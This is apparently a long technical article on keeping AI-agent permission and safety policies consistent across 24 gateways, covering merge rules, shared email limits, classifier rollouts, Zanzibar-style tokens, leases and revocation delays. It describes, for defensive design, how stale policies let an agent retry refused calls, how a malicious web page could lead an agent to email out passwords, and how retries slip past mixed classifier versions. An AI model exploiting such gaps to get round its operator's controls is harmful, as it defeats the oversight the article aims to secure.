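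*GUARDTs* treats reads and writes differently. A write concurrent with a revocation takes effect at first, but each copy reverses it when the revocation arrives. Reads of data written before or concurrently with the revocation remain permitted. A fleet can't rely on this method for outbound emails because they can't be reversed.

Merge rules work worst when administrators revoke each other. Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, calls this the "Duelling Admins" problem. If both revocations stand, a dismissed administrator can retaliate with a revocation backdated to look concurrent with the dismissal. Other copies can't distinguish it from a message the network delayed. If the more senior administrator always wins, a junior can never remove a senior who is willing to backdate. If the order depends on an identifier computed from the change, an attacker can alter trivial details of the change until its identifier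 sorts first. Dougal proposes a trusted arbiter that regularly publishes which changes it has received, so a backdated change that arrives late also sorts late.

An operator with one policy source can already use it to order changes, which for most fleets is simpler than any CRDT. But a careless reissue of the email permission could still reach the source just after the revocation and restore access. To prevent this, the source should require each change to include the version of the policy it was based on, and reject the change if a newer version exists. The second administrator then has to look at the revocation before granting email again. CRDTs are still useful when regions must be able to change the policy while disconnected from each other.

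### Limits that the whole fleet shares

Suppose the operator restores email but limits the fleet to 10,000 outbound emails an hour. Whether a gateway may pass the next email then depends on how many the other 23 have sent that hour.

If each gateway counts only its own emails against the limit, the limit has no effect. Each gateway sends 9,000 an hour, so none reaches the limit of 10,000, but the fleet sends 216,000. Exchanging counts once a minute helps, but the fleet can still send 3,600 emails between exchanges and exceed the limit by nearly that many.

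*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that no protocol can keep a fleet from exceeding a shared limit while every gateway keeps answering from local information. Suppose one email is left in the hourly limit, and gateways A and B have lost contact. If an agent asks only A, A must approve, because an email is left. The same is true of B. If agents ask both, each gateway has the same information it had when it was the only one asked, so both approve and the fleet sends two emails when only one was allowed.

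The proof depends on both gateways being able to use the same email from the limit, so the remedy is to divide the limit between gateways in advance. Dividing 10,000 emails among 24 gateways gives each an allowance of 416, with 16 left over. Each gateway can use its allowance without contacting the others, and the fleet can't exceed the limit regardless of network delays or failures. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) uses this approach in a CRDT called the Bounded Counter, in which each copy holds a share of the total allowance.

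Dividing the limit equally among gateways causes unnecessary refusals when load is uneven. Suppose it is mid-morning in one region and night in the other two. The eight busy gateways each receive 1,000 requests to send email in an hour, and the sixteen quiet ones receive 100 each. The total of 9,600 is within the limit. But the busy gateways can send only 416 each, so they refuse 4,672 emails, while more than 5,000 of the quiet gateways' allowance goes unused.

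The operator can recover some of this by holding back a reserve. If each gateway starts with 200 and the policy source keeps the other 5,200 for gateways that run out, the fleet sends 8,400 of the 9,600. Gateways contact the source only when they need more. One that runs out and can't reach the source refuses further emails, so the fleet stays within the limit. The source must deduct an allowance from its reserve before sending it. This wastes the allowance if the message is lost, but it prevents two gateways from using the same one.

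A gateway needs similar care when it takes an email off the count. If the mail server doesn't reply, the email may have failed, but Zhu and Wang point out that the server may have sent it and only the reply was lost, and that no length of timeout can distinguish the two cases. The gateway therefore has to keep the email on the count until the server confirms that it did not send it and never will.

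Raising the limit itself works like a permission, and lowering it works like a prohibition. If the operator halves the limit to 5,000 emails an hour, each gateway's allowance falls to 208, but a gateway that misses the change can still send 416. If ten gateways miss it, the fleet could send 7,072 emails in the hour.

### Forbidden combinations

Some permissions are dangerous only together. One might let agents read the company's stored passwords, and another might let them send outbound email. An attacker could use a malicious web page to trick an agent with both into emailing out the passwords. The operator therefore adopts a rule that no agent may have both.

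In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014), Bailis and colleagues devised a test for rules like this, called *invariant confluence*. An invariant is a condition that every state must satisfy. In the test, two copies start from the same valid state, make their own changes while staying valid throughout, and are then merged. The changes are invariant confluent if the merged state is valid for every possible pair of copies. Bailis and colleagues proved that copies can stay valid, converge and keep answering requests without coordination if and only if the changes pass this test.

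| Rule | Changes made on two separate copies | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may delete audit logs | Any changes that each copy finds valid | Valid |
| No agent may have both passwords and email | One grants passwords, the other grants email | An agent has both |
| At most 10,000 emails an hour | Each copy counts 6,000 emails | 12,000 emails |
| At least one team's agents can freeze accounts | Each copy revokes the permission from a different team | No team can freeze accounts |

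The audit-log rule passes because a merged policy can contain the forbidden permission only if one of the copies already contained it. The password rule fails because it concerns a pair, and each copy can hold half of it. Both changes in the last row are revocations, so even a change that only removes permissions can break a rule. Bailis and colleagues give a similar case in which a database must always have at least one user, but two copies each delete a different one. Hellerstein places invariant confluence in the same framework as the monotonicity test.

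Choosing a cautious merge rule doesn't solve the password problem. Weber and Bieniusa's intersection rule applies to concurrent permission sets for the same user and the same object, but passwords and email are different objects. They mention a similar danger, in which two administrators concurrently make the same consultant responsible for different companies.

Add-wins is worse still, because it can reach a state that no sequence of the same changes could produce. Preguiça shows this with an example of the following kind. Suppose password access and email access are both off at first. One administrator grants password access and then, as a precaution, revokes email. Another concurrently grants email and then revokes password access. If the four changes happened one after another, the last would be a revocation, so at most one permission would survive. In an add-wins set both survive, because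 each grant is concurrent with the other administrator's revocation of the same permission and overrides it.

A rule that fails the test needs coordination, but only for the changes that could break it. Bailis and colleagues examined the twelve consistency rules of TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten passed, and the other two required sequential order numbers. They confined the coordination for each new order to a single server, and their system then processed 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers. Similarly, an operator whose regions can change policy independently could send only grants of password access or outbound email through one policy source and let the regions issue other permissions themselves.

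The test covers only the rules someone has written down. With 50 permissions there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many to review by hand. It is more practical to label each permission by what it does, such as "reads secrets" or "sends data outside", and forbid combinations of labels.

### Why a retrained classifier is a mixed change

When an operator retrains a classifier, the new version usually blocks some things that the old one let through, and lets through some things that the old one blocked. For example:

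- The old version blocks {phishing email, malware, chemistry homework}.
- The new version blocks {phishing email, malware, fake invoice}.

An update that starts blocking fake invoices and stops blocking chemistry homework is neither a plain prohibition nor a plain permission, because each version blocks something the other allows. While some servers run the old version and others the new, a user who keeps retrying can get through any request that either version allows. The fleet reliably blocks only what both versions block, in this case the phishing email and the malware, which is less than either version blocks alone.

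In practice nobody can list these sets, and an overall score can hide the changes. If the old version blocks 90 of 100 harmful test messages and the new one blocks 95, the new version may be catching eight more while allowing three that the old one blocked. The operator can find those three only by comparing the two versions message by message.

Changing a threshold is simpler. If a classifier scores each message and blocks those at 0.8 or above, lowering the threshold to 0.7 blocks everything it blocked before and possibly more, so the change is purely a prohibition. Raising the threshold is purely a permission.

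### Splitting a mixed update

Any update of this kind can be split into two steps with an intermediate policy. Let Old be the set of actions the current version allows and New the set the next version allows. The intermediate policy allows only the actions in both sets, Old ∩ New. The first step, from Old to the intermediate policy, only removes permissions, and the second, from there to New, only adds them.

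1. List the actions in Old but not New, which are the prohibitions, and those in New but not Old, which are the permissions. For a classifier, run both versions on the same test messages.
2. For a shared limit, use the lower of the old and new values in the intermediate policy, and divide it into allowances.
3. Check Old, New and the intermediate policy against the list of forbidden combinations and against any rule that some agent must always be able to act.
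4. Release the intermediate policy, and wait until every gateway enforces it.
5. Release New, which the gateways can adopt in any order.

In version 42, Old allows email but not calendar reads, and New allows calendar reads but not email, so the intermediate policy allows neither. The operator first forbids email, then permits calendar reads once all 24 gateways block email. For the classifier, the intermediate policy blocks whatever either version blocks, so the operator must temporarily run both versions.

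The wait in step 4 also prevents forbidden combinations during the update. Until the wait ends, every gateway enforces either Old or the intermediate policy, so an agent whose calls pass through several gateways can do no more than Old allows. After that, it can do no more than New allows. But the wait doesn't erase what an agent has already read, so a password it read under Old may still be in its context when New permits email.

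The procedure also leaves a gap when an update replaces something agents need. If the bank switches to a new tool for freezing accounts, the intermediate policy permits neither the old tool nor the new one. The operator should then reverse the order, permitting the new tool everywhere before withdrawing the old one. During the overlap, agents can use anything in either Old or New, so the operator must first check that this larger set contains no forbidden combination.

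## How fresh and how well ordered each policy check must be

Splitting an update determines the order in which the operator releases its parts, but doesn't limit how old a gateway's copy of the policy may be when an agent asks to do something. From weakest to strongest, the guarantees defined earlier are: eventual consistency, causal order, bounded staleness and linearizability. Bounded staleness alone doesn't imply causal order, so each guarantee is assumed here to include the weaker ones. Each stronger guarantee rules out some more unsafe actions but adds some waiting.

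An operator can choose different consistency levels for different parts of the policy. Terry, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2013) built Pileus, a storage system in which the application chooses a consistency level for each transaction, from eventual to strong. A gateway could do the same for tool calls, checking calendar reads against whatever copy of the policy it has and email against a fresher one.

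### What each guarantee still permits

Eventual consistency allows the calendar leak described earlier, in which gateway B applies version 42's permission before its prohibition. To get causal order, the operator numbers its changes and each gateway applies them in sequence. B then holds the permission until the prohibition has arrived, without delaying any agent's call.

Calls sometimes have to wait if the operator also wants to stop an agent from retrying a refused call at a gateway with an older policy. For example, an instance that gateway A has refused under version 42 may retry at B, which still has version 41. To prevent this, the software around the instance can attach the highest version number it has seen to every call, and B then has to catch up to that version before it answers. Terry and colleagues offer a guarantee of this kind, called "monotonic". It delays only the calls that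 reach a gateway behind the attached version. The number has to come from software that the agent can't alter, or a misbehaving agent could leave it out.

Causal order still doesn't cover every case, because a system can only keep the order of influences it can observe. Suppose an administrator revokes the agents' access to a shared folder and then phones a colleague in finance, who saves a list of planned redundancies there. The policy store has no record of the call, so a gateway that hasn't received the revocation lets an agent read the list, and could keep doing so for hours.

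Bounded staleness limits how old a gateway's copy of the policy can be. If the limit is 30 seconds, each gateway needs a message from the policy source at least every 30 seconds, which is less than one message a second across all 24 gateways. No call waits while these messages keep arriving. If they stop, the gateway can no longer answer from its copy once that copy is 30 seconds old.

But if the colleague saves the list ten seconds after the revocation, a gateway that is the full 30 seconds behind lets agents read it for another 20. Linearizability would prevent that, and the simplest way to get it is to send every check to the policy source. A check in the gateway's own memory takes about a tenth of a millisecond. If the round trip to the source takes 150 milliseconds on average, then at 6,000 guarded calls a second, about 900 calls would be waiting at any moment, or nine if only outbound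 email went to the source.

Even with this guarantee, an email can go out after the update that prohibits it. A check can finish with "allow" just before the update, and the mail server can send the message just after it. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the checks, and every check gave the right answer.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Google had the folder problem on a much larger scale. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and other Google services, and decides whether a user may perform a particular action on an object. The paper calls the danger the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has lost access sees material added afterwards. This can happen in two ways.

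- **Changes applied in the wrong order.** Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder. The documents inherit the folder's list. If a check takes account of the move but not the removal, Bob can read them.
- **An old list applied to new content.** Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add text to the document. Only one access list has changed, so there are no two changes to put in order. Bob can still read the new text if a server uses the list from before his removal.

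To keep changes in order, Zanzibar stores access lists in Spanner, Google's globally distributed database, which gives every write a timestamp. If change *x* could have influenced change *y*, then *x* has the lower timestamp. Zanzibar evaluates each check against a snapshot, which contains all writes up to a chosen time and only those. Any snapshot that includes Charlie's move therefore also includes Bob's removal, even if Alice asked Charlie by phone. Pang and colleagues contrast this with Lamport clocks, an older way of ordering events that requires every participant to take part in the bookkeeping, which people on the phone don't do.

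Ordering alone doesn't help with the added text, because an old snapshot can be perfectly well ordered. Google could have evaluated every check at the latest snapshot, but that would have required global synchronisation, with slow round trips and limited availability. Instead, Zanzibar issues a token called a *zookie*:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar evaluates this check at the latest snapshot.
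2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a zookie that encodes the snapshot's timestamp. Bob's removal, like every access change before the edit, has a lower timestamp.
3. The application stores the zookie together with the new text in one atomic write, so that neither can exist without the other.
4. When someone tries to open the document, the application sends the stored zookie with the check. Zanzibar may use any snapshot at least as recent as the zookie.

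Suppose Bob's removal has timestamp 100 and the new text has a zookie of 105. A server whose data reaches only to 98 has to fetch newer data before it can answer. A server whose data reaches to 110 can answer at once, even if the time is now 5,000. Its copy is very old, but it includes every change made before the text was written, including Bob's removal. It doesn't include later changes, so if Alice had removed somebody else at 3,000, that person could still get in.

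With the token, called a zookie, checks rarely have to wait because most content is more than a few seconds old. Spanner's copies exchange signals every eight seconds, so Pang and colleagues call a request "Safe" if its zookie is more than ten seconds old and "Recent" otherwise. Servers can usually answer Safe requests from data in their own region, but Recent requests often require contacting another region. In a sample week in December 2018, Safe checks outnumbered Recent ones by about a hundred to one. At their slowest during that week, half the Safe checks finished within about 3 milliseconds, 95% within 11 and 99.9% within 93.

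Zanzibar then held more than two trillion permission records, with copies in more than 30 locations, and handled up to 4.2 million checks a second. Over three years its availability stayed above 99.999%. A Safe request counted as successful if it finished within 5 seconds, and a Recent one if it finished within 15, so the availability figure is a poor guide to how long an agent would wait when the system is slow.

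### A secret in a revoked folder

The method applies to the redundancy list almost unchanged. A fleet with one policy source can use it without Spanner's clocks, because the source already numbers every version and the version number can replace the timestamp.

Suppose the revocation produces version 50. When the colleague in finance saves the list, the file tool gets the current version number, 50, from the policy source and stores it with the file. When an agent behind gateway B later tries to read the file, the file tool passes that number to B. B holds only version 49, so it has to fetch the change or refuse the read. The system doesn't need to track the phone call, because the file tool contacted the source after the revocation. Each save requires one round trip to the policy source, and reads wait only at gateways that are behind.

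The protection covers only what people save after the revocation. Files already in the folder have lower numbers, so B keeps serving them until version 50 arrives. Google can accept this because Bob could have read the old documents the day before. But an operator that revokes access because an attacker has taken over an agent also wants to stop the agent from copying the old files.

Every request for the folder must also include the number, whichever route it takes. When a request has no zookie, Zanzibar picks a reasonably recent snapshot, which keeps the response fast. For a folder that may hold secrets, it would be safer to use the latest version when the number is missing.

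The method works poorly for the email prohibition. A policy can forbid an outbound email whatever it contains, so there may be no newly saved object to hold a token. The operator has to rely on a staleness limit, a check at the source, or some control at the mail server.

### A correct source behind stale copies

A vendor's claim that its policy database is linearizable, even when true, covers only reads of the database. The fleet's gateways read from memory, and the delays of each copy between the database and the gateway add up. Suppose a regional store can be 10 seconds behind the source, a gateway reloads its rules every 10 seconds, and the gateway reuses stored approvals for up to 35 seconds, as OpenAI's Control Room did. An approval can then be 55 seconds out of date. If every gateway is that late, the fleet sends 3,300 forbidden emails after the database has confirmed the prohibition.

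Zanzibar also caches heavily, including partial results, and still keeps its guarantee. It stores each result under a key that includes the snapshot's timestamp, so a server never reuses a result from one snapshot for a check at another. Zanzibar rounds these timestamps up to the next one or ten seconds so that many checks can share results. A gateway could similarly include the policy version in its cache keys, so that it would never use an approval stored under version 41 for a check under version 42. This doesn't help if the gateway hasn't been notified of version 42, so the operator still needs a limit on how late that notice can arrive.

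Policy can also go stale in copies that no programmer set up as a cache. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution's agent that looked up its rules in a document store. An automated feed delivered a new policy on identity checks, but a person had to approve the document before it entered the store. Until then, the agent put customers through extra checks that the new policy no longer required. The internal audit team found the problem, which operational monitoring had missed. Although the agent erred on the strict side, the institution still faced a possible complaint of unfair treatment. A staleness limit that counts only the time machines take to copy the rules would not cover the wait for approval.

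### Between the check and the action

The email sent just after the prohibition is an example of a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something, the world changes, and the program acts on the old answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied these flaws in agents built on language models, where the state can change between successive tool calls because nothing makes two calls a single step. It tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring the relevant state for changes, and fusing two tools into one. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the combined defences reduced the share of flawed runs from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. That work dealt with changes to things like files and web pages, but the remaining 8% is a reason not to rely on defences around the agent to handle policy changes.

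*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the same flaw in policy checks "stale authorization". As with the last email allowed under a shared limit, two requests can pass against the same balance and together overspend it. Human review lengthens the gap between the check and the spending. If one agent's request waits for review while another agent spends the rest of the budget, the reviewer's approval is based on an outdated balance. The system therefore has to check the request again after the reviewer approves it.

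In the example fleet, a half-second gap between check and sending means that at any moment 30 emails have been approved but not yet sent. If one outbound email in a hundred also waits ten minutes for a person to approve it, another 360 are in the queue. Even a prohibition that reached every gateway instantly would not stop any of these emails, because they have already passed the policy check.

The tool that performs the action can catch these calls. Each gateway stamps its approvals with the policy version it used, and the tool rejects any approval whose version is below a minimum. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives a trading example that happens to use the same numbers as this fleet. The system approves an order under "epoch" 41 and queues it. Before a worker submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and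 the epoch rises to 42. The enforcement point next to the broker then rejects the order, which needs full reauthorisation. Shajari implemented this for a simulated broker and tested that it rejected stale orders.

For the email prohibition, the operator records version 42 and sets the mail tool's minimum to 42. Gateway B, still on version 41, approves an email and stamps it 41. The mail tool rejects the call because 41 is below its minimum. This check uses only the version numbers, not the rule itself, and works however many of the 24 gateways are behind. The new minimum still has to reach the mail tool, so the operator depends on one copy being up to date instead of 24.

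The tool determines how much of the gap remains. If it compares the numbers, pauses and then sends, the minimum can rise during the pause. Shajari therefore makes the strength of the guarantee depend on the mechanism that commits the action. A database can make a write conditional on the version, so that the comparison and write happen together. Another company's mail server doesn't support this, so the operator can at best run the comparison on the last machine it controls.

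Stamps also cause needless refusals, because a tool that rejects every call stamped 41 will reject some that both versions allow. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which the policy changed before agents committed their actions. A version check eliminated wrong commits but accepted only 83 of 120 authorised actions. When the system reread the policy, all 120 went through. An up-to-date gateway should therefore recheck a rejected call before the agent is told that the call failed.

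The operator can avoid many of these second checks by raising a tool's minimum version only when a change removes a permission from that tool's users. Version 42 raises the minimum for the mail tool, but the calendar tool can keep accepting approvals stamped 41 for anything version 41 allowed. Shajari's epoch similarly rises only when an agent's effective authority changes, but it rises for new permissions as well as lost ones.

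### "Allowed under version 41" and "allowed now"

An approval stamped with a policy version is useful even when it is old. "Version 41 allows this email" refers to a fixed set of rules and a fixed call, so it stays true whatever the operator decides later. Gateways can therefore copy, cache and log it without coordination.

"This email is allowed now" means that version 41 of the policy allows the email and that no later version forbids it. The second part can become false if the policy changes while the approval is on its way to the mail tool, so the mail tool confirms that version 41 is still recent enough just before sending the email.

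An investigator needs to know whether a decision was correct under the policy in force at the time. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a governance system for companies' agents, makes this possible by recording which policy each decision used. When somebody replays an old request, the system applies the old policy, which it identifies by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the policy. Live requests get the active policy. If the policy changes between 11:59 and 12:05, an email that a gateway approved at 11:59 is still a correct decision in the audit, even if the same email would be a violation at 12:05.

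### How much consistency is enough

An operator could reasonably object that it doesn't need most of this. Lee and Winslett (2006), in *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)*, argue that the level of consistency in a policy check should depend solely on the security requirements of whoever evaluates the policy. They wrote about systems such as trust negotiation, in which separate parties prove things to each other with certified credentials gathered from many places over time. These systems have no shared global state to check against. Lee and Winslett also see little incentive for other parties to join the elaborate schemes that databases use, since those parties gain little from helping one evaluator to be certain.

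This doesn't justify stale checks. Lee and Winslett also show that the most intuitive definition of consistency sometimes fails to provide basic safety, and they propose stricter definitions that add little overhead. *On the Consistency of Distributed Proofs with Hidden Subtrees* extends such work to proofs whose details are partly hidden. It builds on the finding that authorisation systems are open to attack if they don't sample a consistent snapshot.

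The argument about incentives fails for a fleet with one operator. The operator owns all 24 gateways and can make them cooperate. It also bears the harm whichever gateway makes the mistake, and the gateways' needs aren't separate, since an agent that gateway A refuses can try gateway B. But the principle that security needs should set the consistency level still applies if "the evaluator" means the operator and the operator chooses the level for each rule.

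*Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions*, by Iskander, Trainor, Lee and colleagues, studies something close to the one-operator case. A database transaction runs across several servers, each with its own copy of the policy, and a master policy server holds the latest version number. *View consistency* requires all the servers in the transaction to use the same version, while *global consistency* requires them all to use the latest one. View consistency does not enforce the email prohibition, because 24 gateways that all use version 41 are view consistent but still send the email.

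The simulations ran on 38 small computers, with an artificial 75-millisecond delay to imitate long distances. In most cases, global consistency, which requires asking the master server for the latest version, made transactions only slightly slower than view consistency did. The fastest design left all authorisation checks until the transaction was about to commit, and took effectively the same time as an ordinary commit without those checks. Designs that enforced agreement at every step were slower, especially when the policy changed often.

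Those transactions already had to coordinate before committing, so the policy check could use the same messages. A gateway's call involves no such coordination, so checking the source adds a round trip. In the example fleet, that is a reason to check the source for the 60 outbound emails each second and use local copies for most of the other 5,940 calls.

Iskander and colleagues also recommend different levels for different systems. For a university's event bookings, where policies seldom change, they suggest a check at each step and another at commit. For a sales database with confidential customer records and frequent staff changes, they suggest the strictest design, which repeats earlier checks whenever a newer policy appears. These recommendations support Lee and Winslett's principle in a setting where their point about incentives doesn't apply.

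## Choosing how gateways learn of a change, and the delay each way leaves

Once an operator has decided how fresh a check must be, it needs a way to keep all 24 gateways that fresh. The policy source can send each change to the gateways (push), or the gateways can request changes at regular intervals (polling). A gateway can also hold its copy of the policy under a lease that expires unless the source renews it, or query the source before every call. The source can also give each instance a credential valid for a fixed number of operations, called a budget.

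For outbound email in the example fleet, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Longest time version 41 can stay in use | Load at the policy source |
|---|---|---|
| Push | No limit if a message is lost | 24 messages per change |
| Polling every 5 seconds | About 5 seconds, but no limit if polls fail | 4.8 requests a second |
| 60-second lease per gateway | 60 seconds | 0.4 renewals a second |
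| Check before every email | No stale copy at the moment of the check | 60 requests a second |
| Budget of 50 emails per instance | No time limit, but at most 50 emails per instance | 1.2 renewals a second |

### Push and polling

With push, the source records version 42 and sends it to every connected gateway, which loads it and returns an acknowledgement. If every message arrives, the only delay is the time it takes to deliver and load the new version. But a gateway whose connection has dropped receives nothing, just as it would if the policy hadn't changed, so it keeps applying version 41. In an experiment in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a policy engine still on the old policy allowed all 112 of its calls, while an updated engine denied all 113 of its calls.

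The source could wait for all 24 acknowledgements before confirming a change, but then one broken gateway could delay the confirmation indefinitely. The Andrew file system, described in *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), had the same problem in the 1980s. Its server notified client machines when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a client, it let the change go ahead, and the client might keep using the old file. Andrew used a poll every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. With the same arrangement in the fleet, a gateway that missed the email prohibition could pass up to 1,500 emails.

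*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reports measurements of a system that relies on polling alone. The broker is a gateway for agents that change cloud infrastructure. Three copies polled a central service every 5 seconds for the current revocation number and rejected any action approved under an older one. After the number was raised, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to reject every request. The average fits the polling interval, since a change falls on average halfway between two polls. Checking the number took a median of 0.03 milliseconds when it was in memory, compared with 2.4 when the broker had to fetch it.

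Polling typically fails when the software treats an unanswered poll as "no change", which leaves the gateway as exposed to missed changes as it would be under push. In He and Yu's broker, the stored number expires after 5 seconds, and the broker then rejects everything until it can fetch the number again.

The 5.2 seconds covers only new requests. For each approved action, the broker issues a temporary cloud credential, which lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes (a system for running software on clusters) and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud. A credential issued just before the revocation can stay valid for that long afterward, although it works only for a narrow task. He and Yu also warn that thousands of brokers polling this often would put a heavy load on the central service. That isn't a concern with 24 gateways, but if all 12,000 instances polled directly, the source would receive 2,400 requests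 a second.

### Leases

A lease limits the damage from a lost message because the old copy expires without one. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for workstations that kept copies of files from a server. Applied to a policy, their method works like this:

1. Gateway B fetches version 41 from the policy source and receives a 60-second lease with it.
2. Until the lease runs out, B answers calls from memory.
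3. After that, B has to renew the lease before it can use its copy again. If the policy has changed, B gets the new version.
4. When an administrator submits version 42, the source stops granting leases on version 41. It asks each gateway to give up its copy, and waits for the gateways that don't reply until their leases have run out.
5. The source then puts version 42 into force and confirms the change.

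The wait in step 4 ensures that no gateway is still using version 41 when the administrator receives the confirmation. This gives linearizability, and an unreachable gateway can delay the change by at most 60 seconds. But emails the new version would block can still go out during that time. They count as correctly allowed only because the change hasn't finished, even if they leak the information the administrator is trying to protect.

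If the source can reach a gateway, that gateway can start refusing outbound email as soon as it receives the prohibition, because refusing a forbidden action is safe even on partial information. Only the calendar permission has to wait until the last lease on version 41 has ended. Combining push with leases leaves the full 60-second delay only at gateways that missed the message.

Leases depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long a cache may use a lease as

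usable term = lease term − delivery time − clock allowance

or zero if the result is negative. The delivery time includes sending, travel and receipt, and the clock allowance covers disagreement between the two clocks. If a 60-second lease takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the allowance is one second, B may use it for 58.9 seconds. With a one-second lease, B's usable term would be zero, while the source would still have to wait for the lease to expire before changing the policy. Gray and Cheriton therefore point out that having no lease is better than having a very short one.

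Clock errors are dangerous when the source's clock runs fast or B's runs slow, because the source may treat the lease as over while B is still using it. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. If the source states the lease as a duration, the two clocks don't have to show the same time of day, and only drift matters. A clock that loses one second in every hundred stretches a 60-second lease to about 60.6 seconds, which a one-second allowance covers.

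For N caches that each make R reads a second, Gray and Cheriton estimate the renewal traffic at the server as

messages per second = 2NR / (1 + R × usable term)

In their file system, a workstation made 0.864 reads a second, and a 10-second lease cut traffic to about 10% of what checking every read would have required. A gateway reads its policy 250 times a second, so even short leases save far more. Without leases, the 24 gateways would exchange 12,000 messages a second with the source, counting requests and replies. A 5-second lease cuts that to about 10, and a 60-second lease to 0.8. The longer lease therefore saves this operator little extra load. A better reason to choose it is that short leases turn brief network faults into interruptions, because a gateway whose lease has lapsed must refuse calls or follow a fallback rule.

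Long leases can also delay changes after the source crashes. When it restarts, the source still has to honour the leases it granted earlier. The simplest way is to record the longest term it has granted and, after a restart, delay all changes for that long. With one-hour leases, an emergency prohibition submitted just after a restart might have to wait an hour.

Gray and Cheriton describe an optimisation for files that many machines read and few people change, such as standard commands. A safety policy fits that description. The server groups these files under a few leases and regularly broadcasts an extension to all clients. To change a file, the server leaves its lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. The server doesn't need a list of leaseholders, and clients don't need to request renewals. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale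 Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues also grouped objects under shared leases, and found that this could cut server message traffic by 40% on a record of web accesses.

### Checking with the source on every call

If a gateway queries the policy source before each call, the answer always comes from the newest version, and the only remaining delay is between the answer and the action. However, every call needs a round trip to the source, and an outage there stops the fleet immediately, whereas leases would let gateways continue for a while.

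OAuth 2.0, a standard for access tokens, defines a check of this kind called introspection. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security company ERNW, reports that Microsoft does not offer introspection in Entra ID, its sign-in service, on the grounds that an extra round trip for every call is too expensive and doesn't scale. That argument is much weaker for a fleet that needs to check only 60 emails a second.

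A token that the receiver can verify offline is very hard to revoke, but having a service confirm each token adds a network step to every transaction. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a common compromise, in which tokens last about five minutes before the agent has to refresh them. Such a token works like a lease, and the example fleet could send 18,000 forbidden emails in those five minutes.

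### Continuous Access Evaluation

Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is an industry standard that combines expiring tokens with pushed notices of changes. In Microsoft's version, Entra ID issues a signed access token, normally valid for about an hour, which a service such as Exchange checks without contacting Entra ID. If an administrator disables the account, Entra ID sends an event to the service. The next time a client presents the token, the service rejects it even though it hasn't expired, and sends the client back to Entra ID for a new one.

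Microsoft publishes delays for several kinds of change. ERNW measured some of these delays, but only three times for each combination of service and event, so its figures are a rough guide.

| Change | Delay according to Microsoft | Delay measured by ERNW |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event, such as a disabled account or changed password | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–40 seconds on SharePoint and Teams, often up to 5 minutes on Exchange |
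| A user moves outside the permitted network | Instant | 0 seconds every time |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to a day, or two hours in optimised cases | Not tested |
| An administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes on SharePoint and Teams, 35–40 on Exchange | Not reported |

Location checks are instant because each request arrives with its address, which the service compares with the rule it already holds about permitted networks. Changing the rule itself can take up to a day. An operator that reads "instant enforcement" in a vendor's description should therefore ask whether it applies to changes in the facts or to changes in the rules, such as the email prohibition. Microsoft's workaround for urgent policy changes is to revoke the affected users' sessions, so their clients have to return to Entra ID, which then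 applies the new policy.

Microsoft also lengthened tokens to as much as 28 hours in CAE sessions, since it now relies on events rather than expiry to revoke access. It says this makes applications more stable without weakening security, but ERNW objects that this is true only if events cover every relevant change and arrive promptly. ERNW found CAE support in 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources it could check, and only seven of those issued the longer tokens. Clients also choose whether to request a CAE token, so an attacker with a stolen refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, may be able to request an ordinary one that CAE events can't revoke. Where a resource does issue the longer tokens, a missed event can leave access open for 28 hours instead of about one. A gateway that applied version 41 for that long would pass 252,000 forbidden emails.

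Before adopting CAE, Microsoft tried shorter tokens and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". This is a reason to avoid very short leases, though probably a weaker one for gateways, which can renew in the background without a user signing in.

Support for software identities is narrower. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general programming interface, and three revocation events: an identity being disabled, deleted, or detected as high risk. Developers have to opt in. For AI agents, Microsoft re-evaluates access policies each time an agent requests a token, typically when the old one expires or after a critical event. An operator using this system should therefore plan for a rule change to take effect when an agent next requests a token.

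### Limiting operations instead of time

A faster agent can do more harm within a time limit. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore proposes credentials that expire after a set number of operations, and compares them with three methods that limit time. The comparison counts the operations an agent can carry out after the authority starts a revocation. In the formulas, v is the agent's speed in operations per tick (an abstract unit of simulated time), TTL is the lifetime of a lease, and n is the operation budget.

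| Method | Upper bound | Settings | Unauthorised operations at v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | v × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
| Polling | v × (network delay + check interval) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Lease | v × TTL | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Budget | n | 50 operations | 50 |

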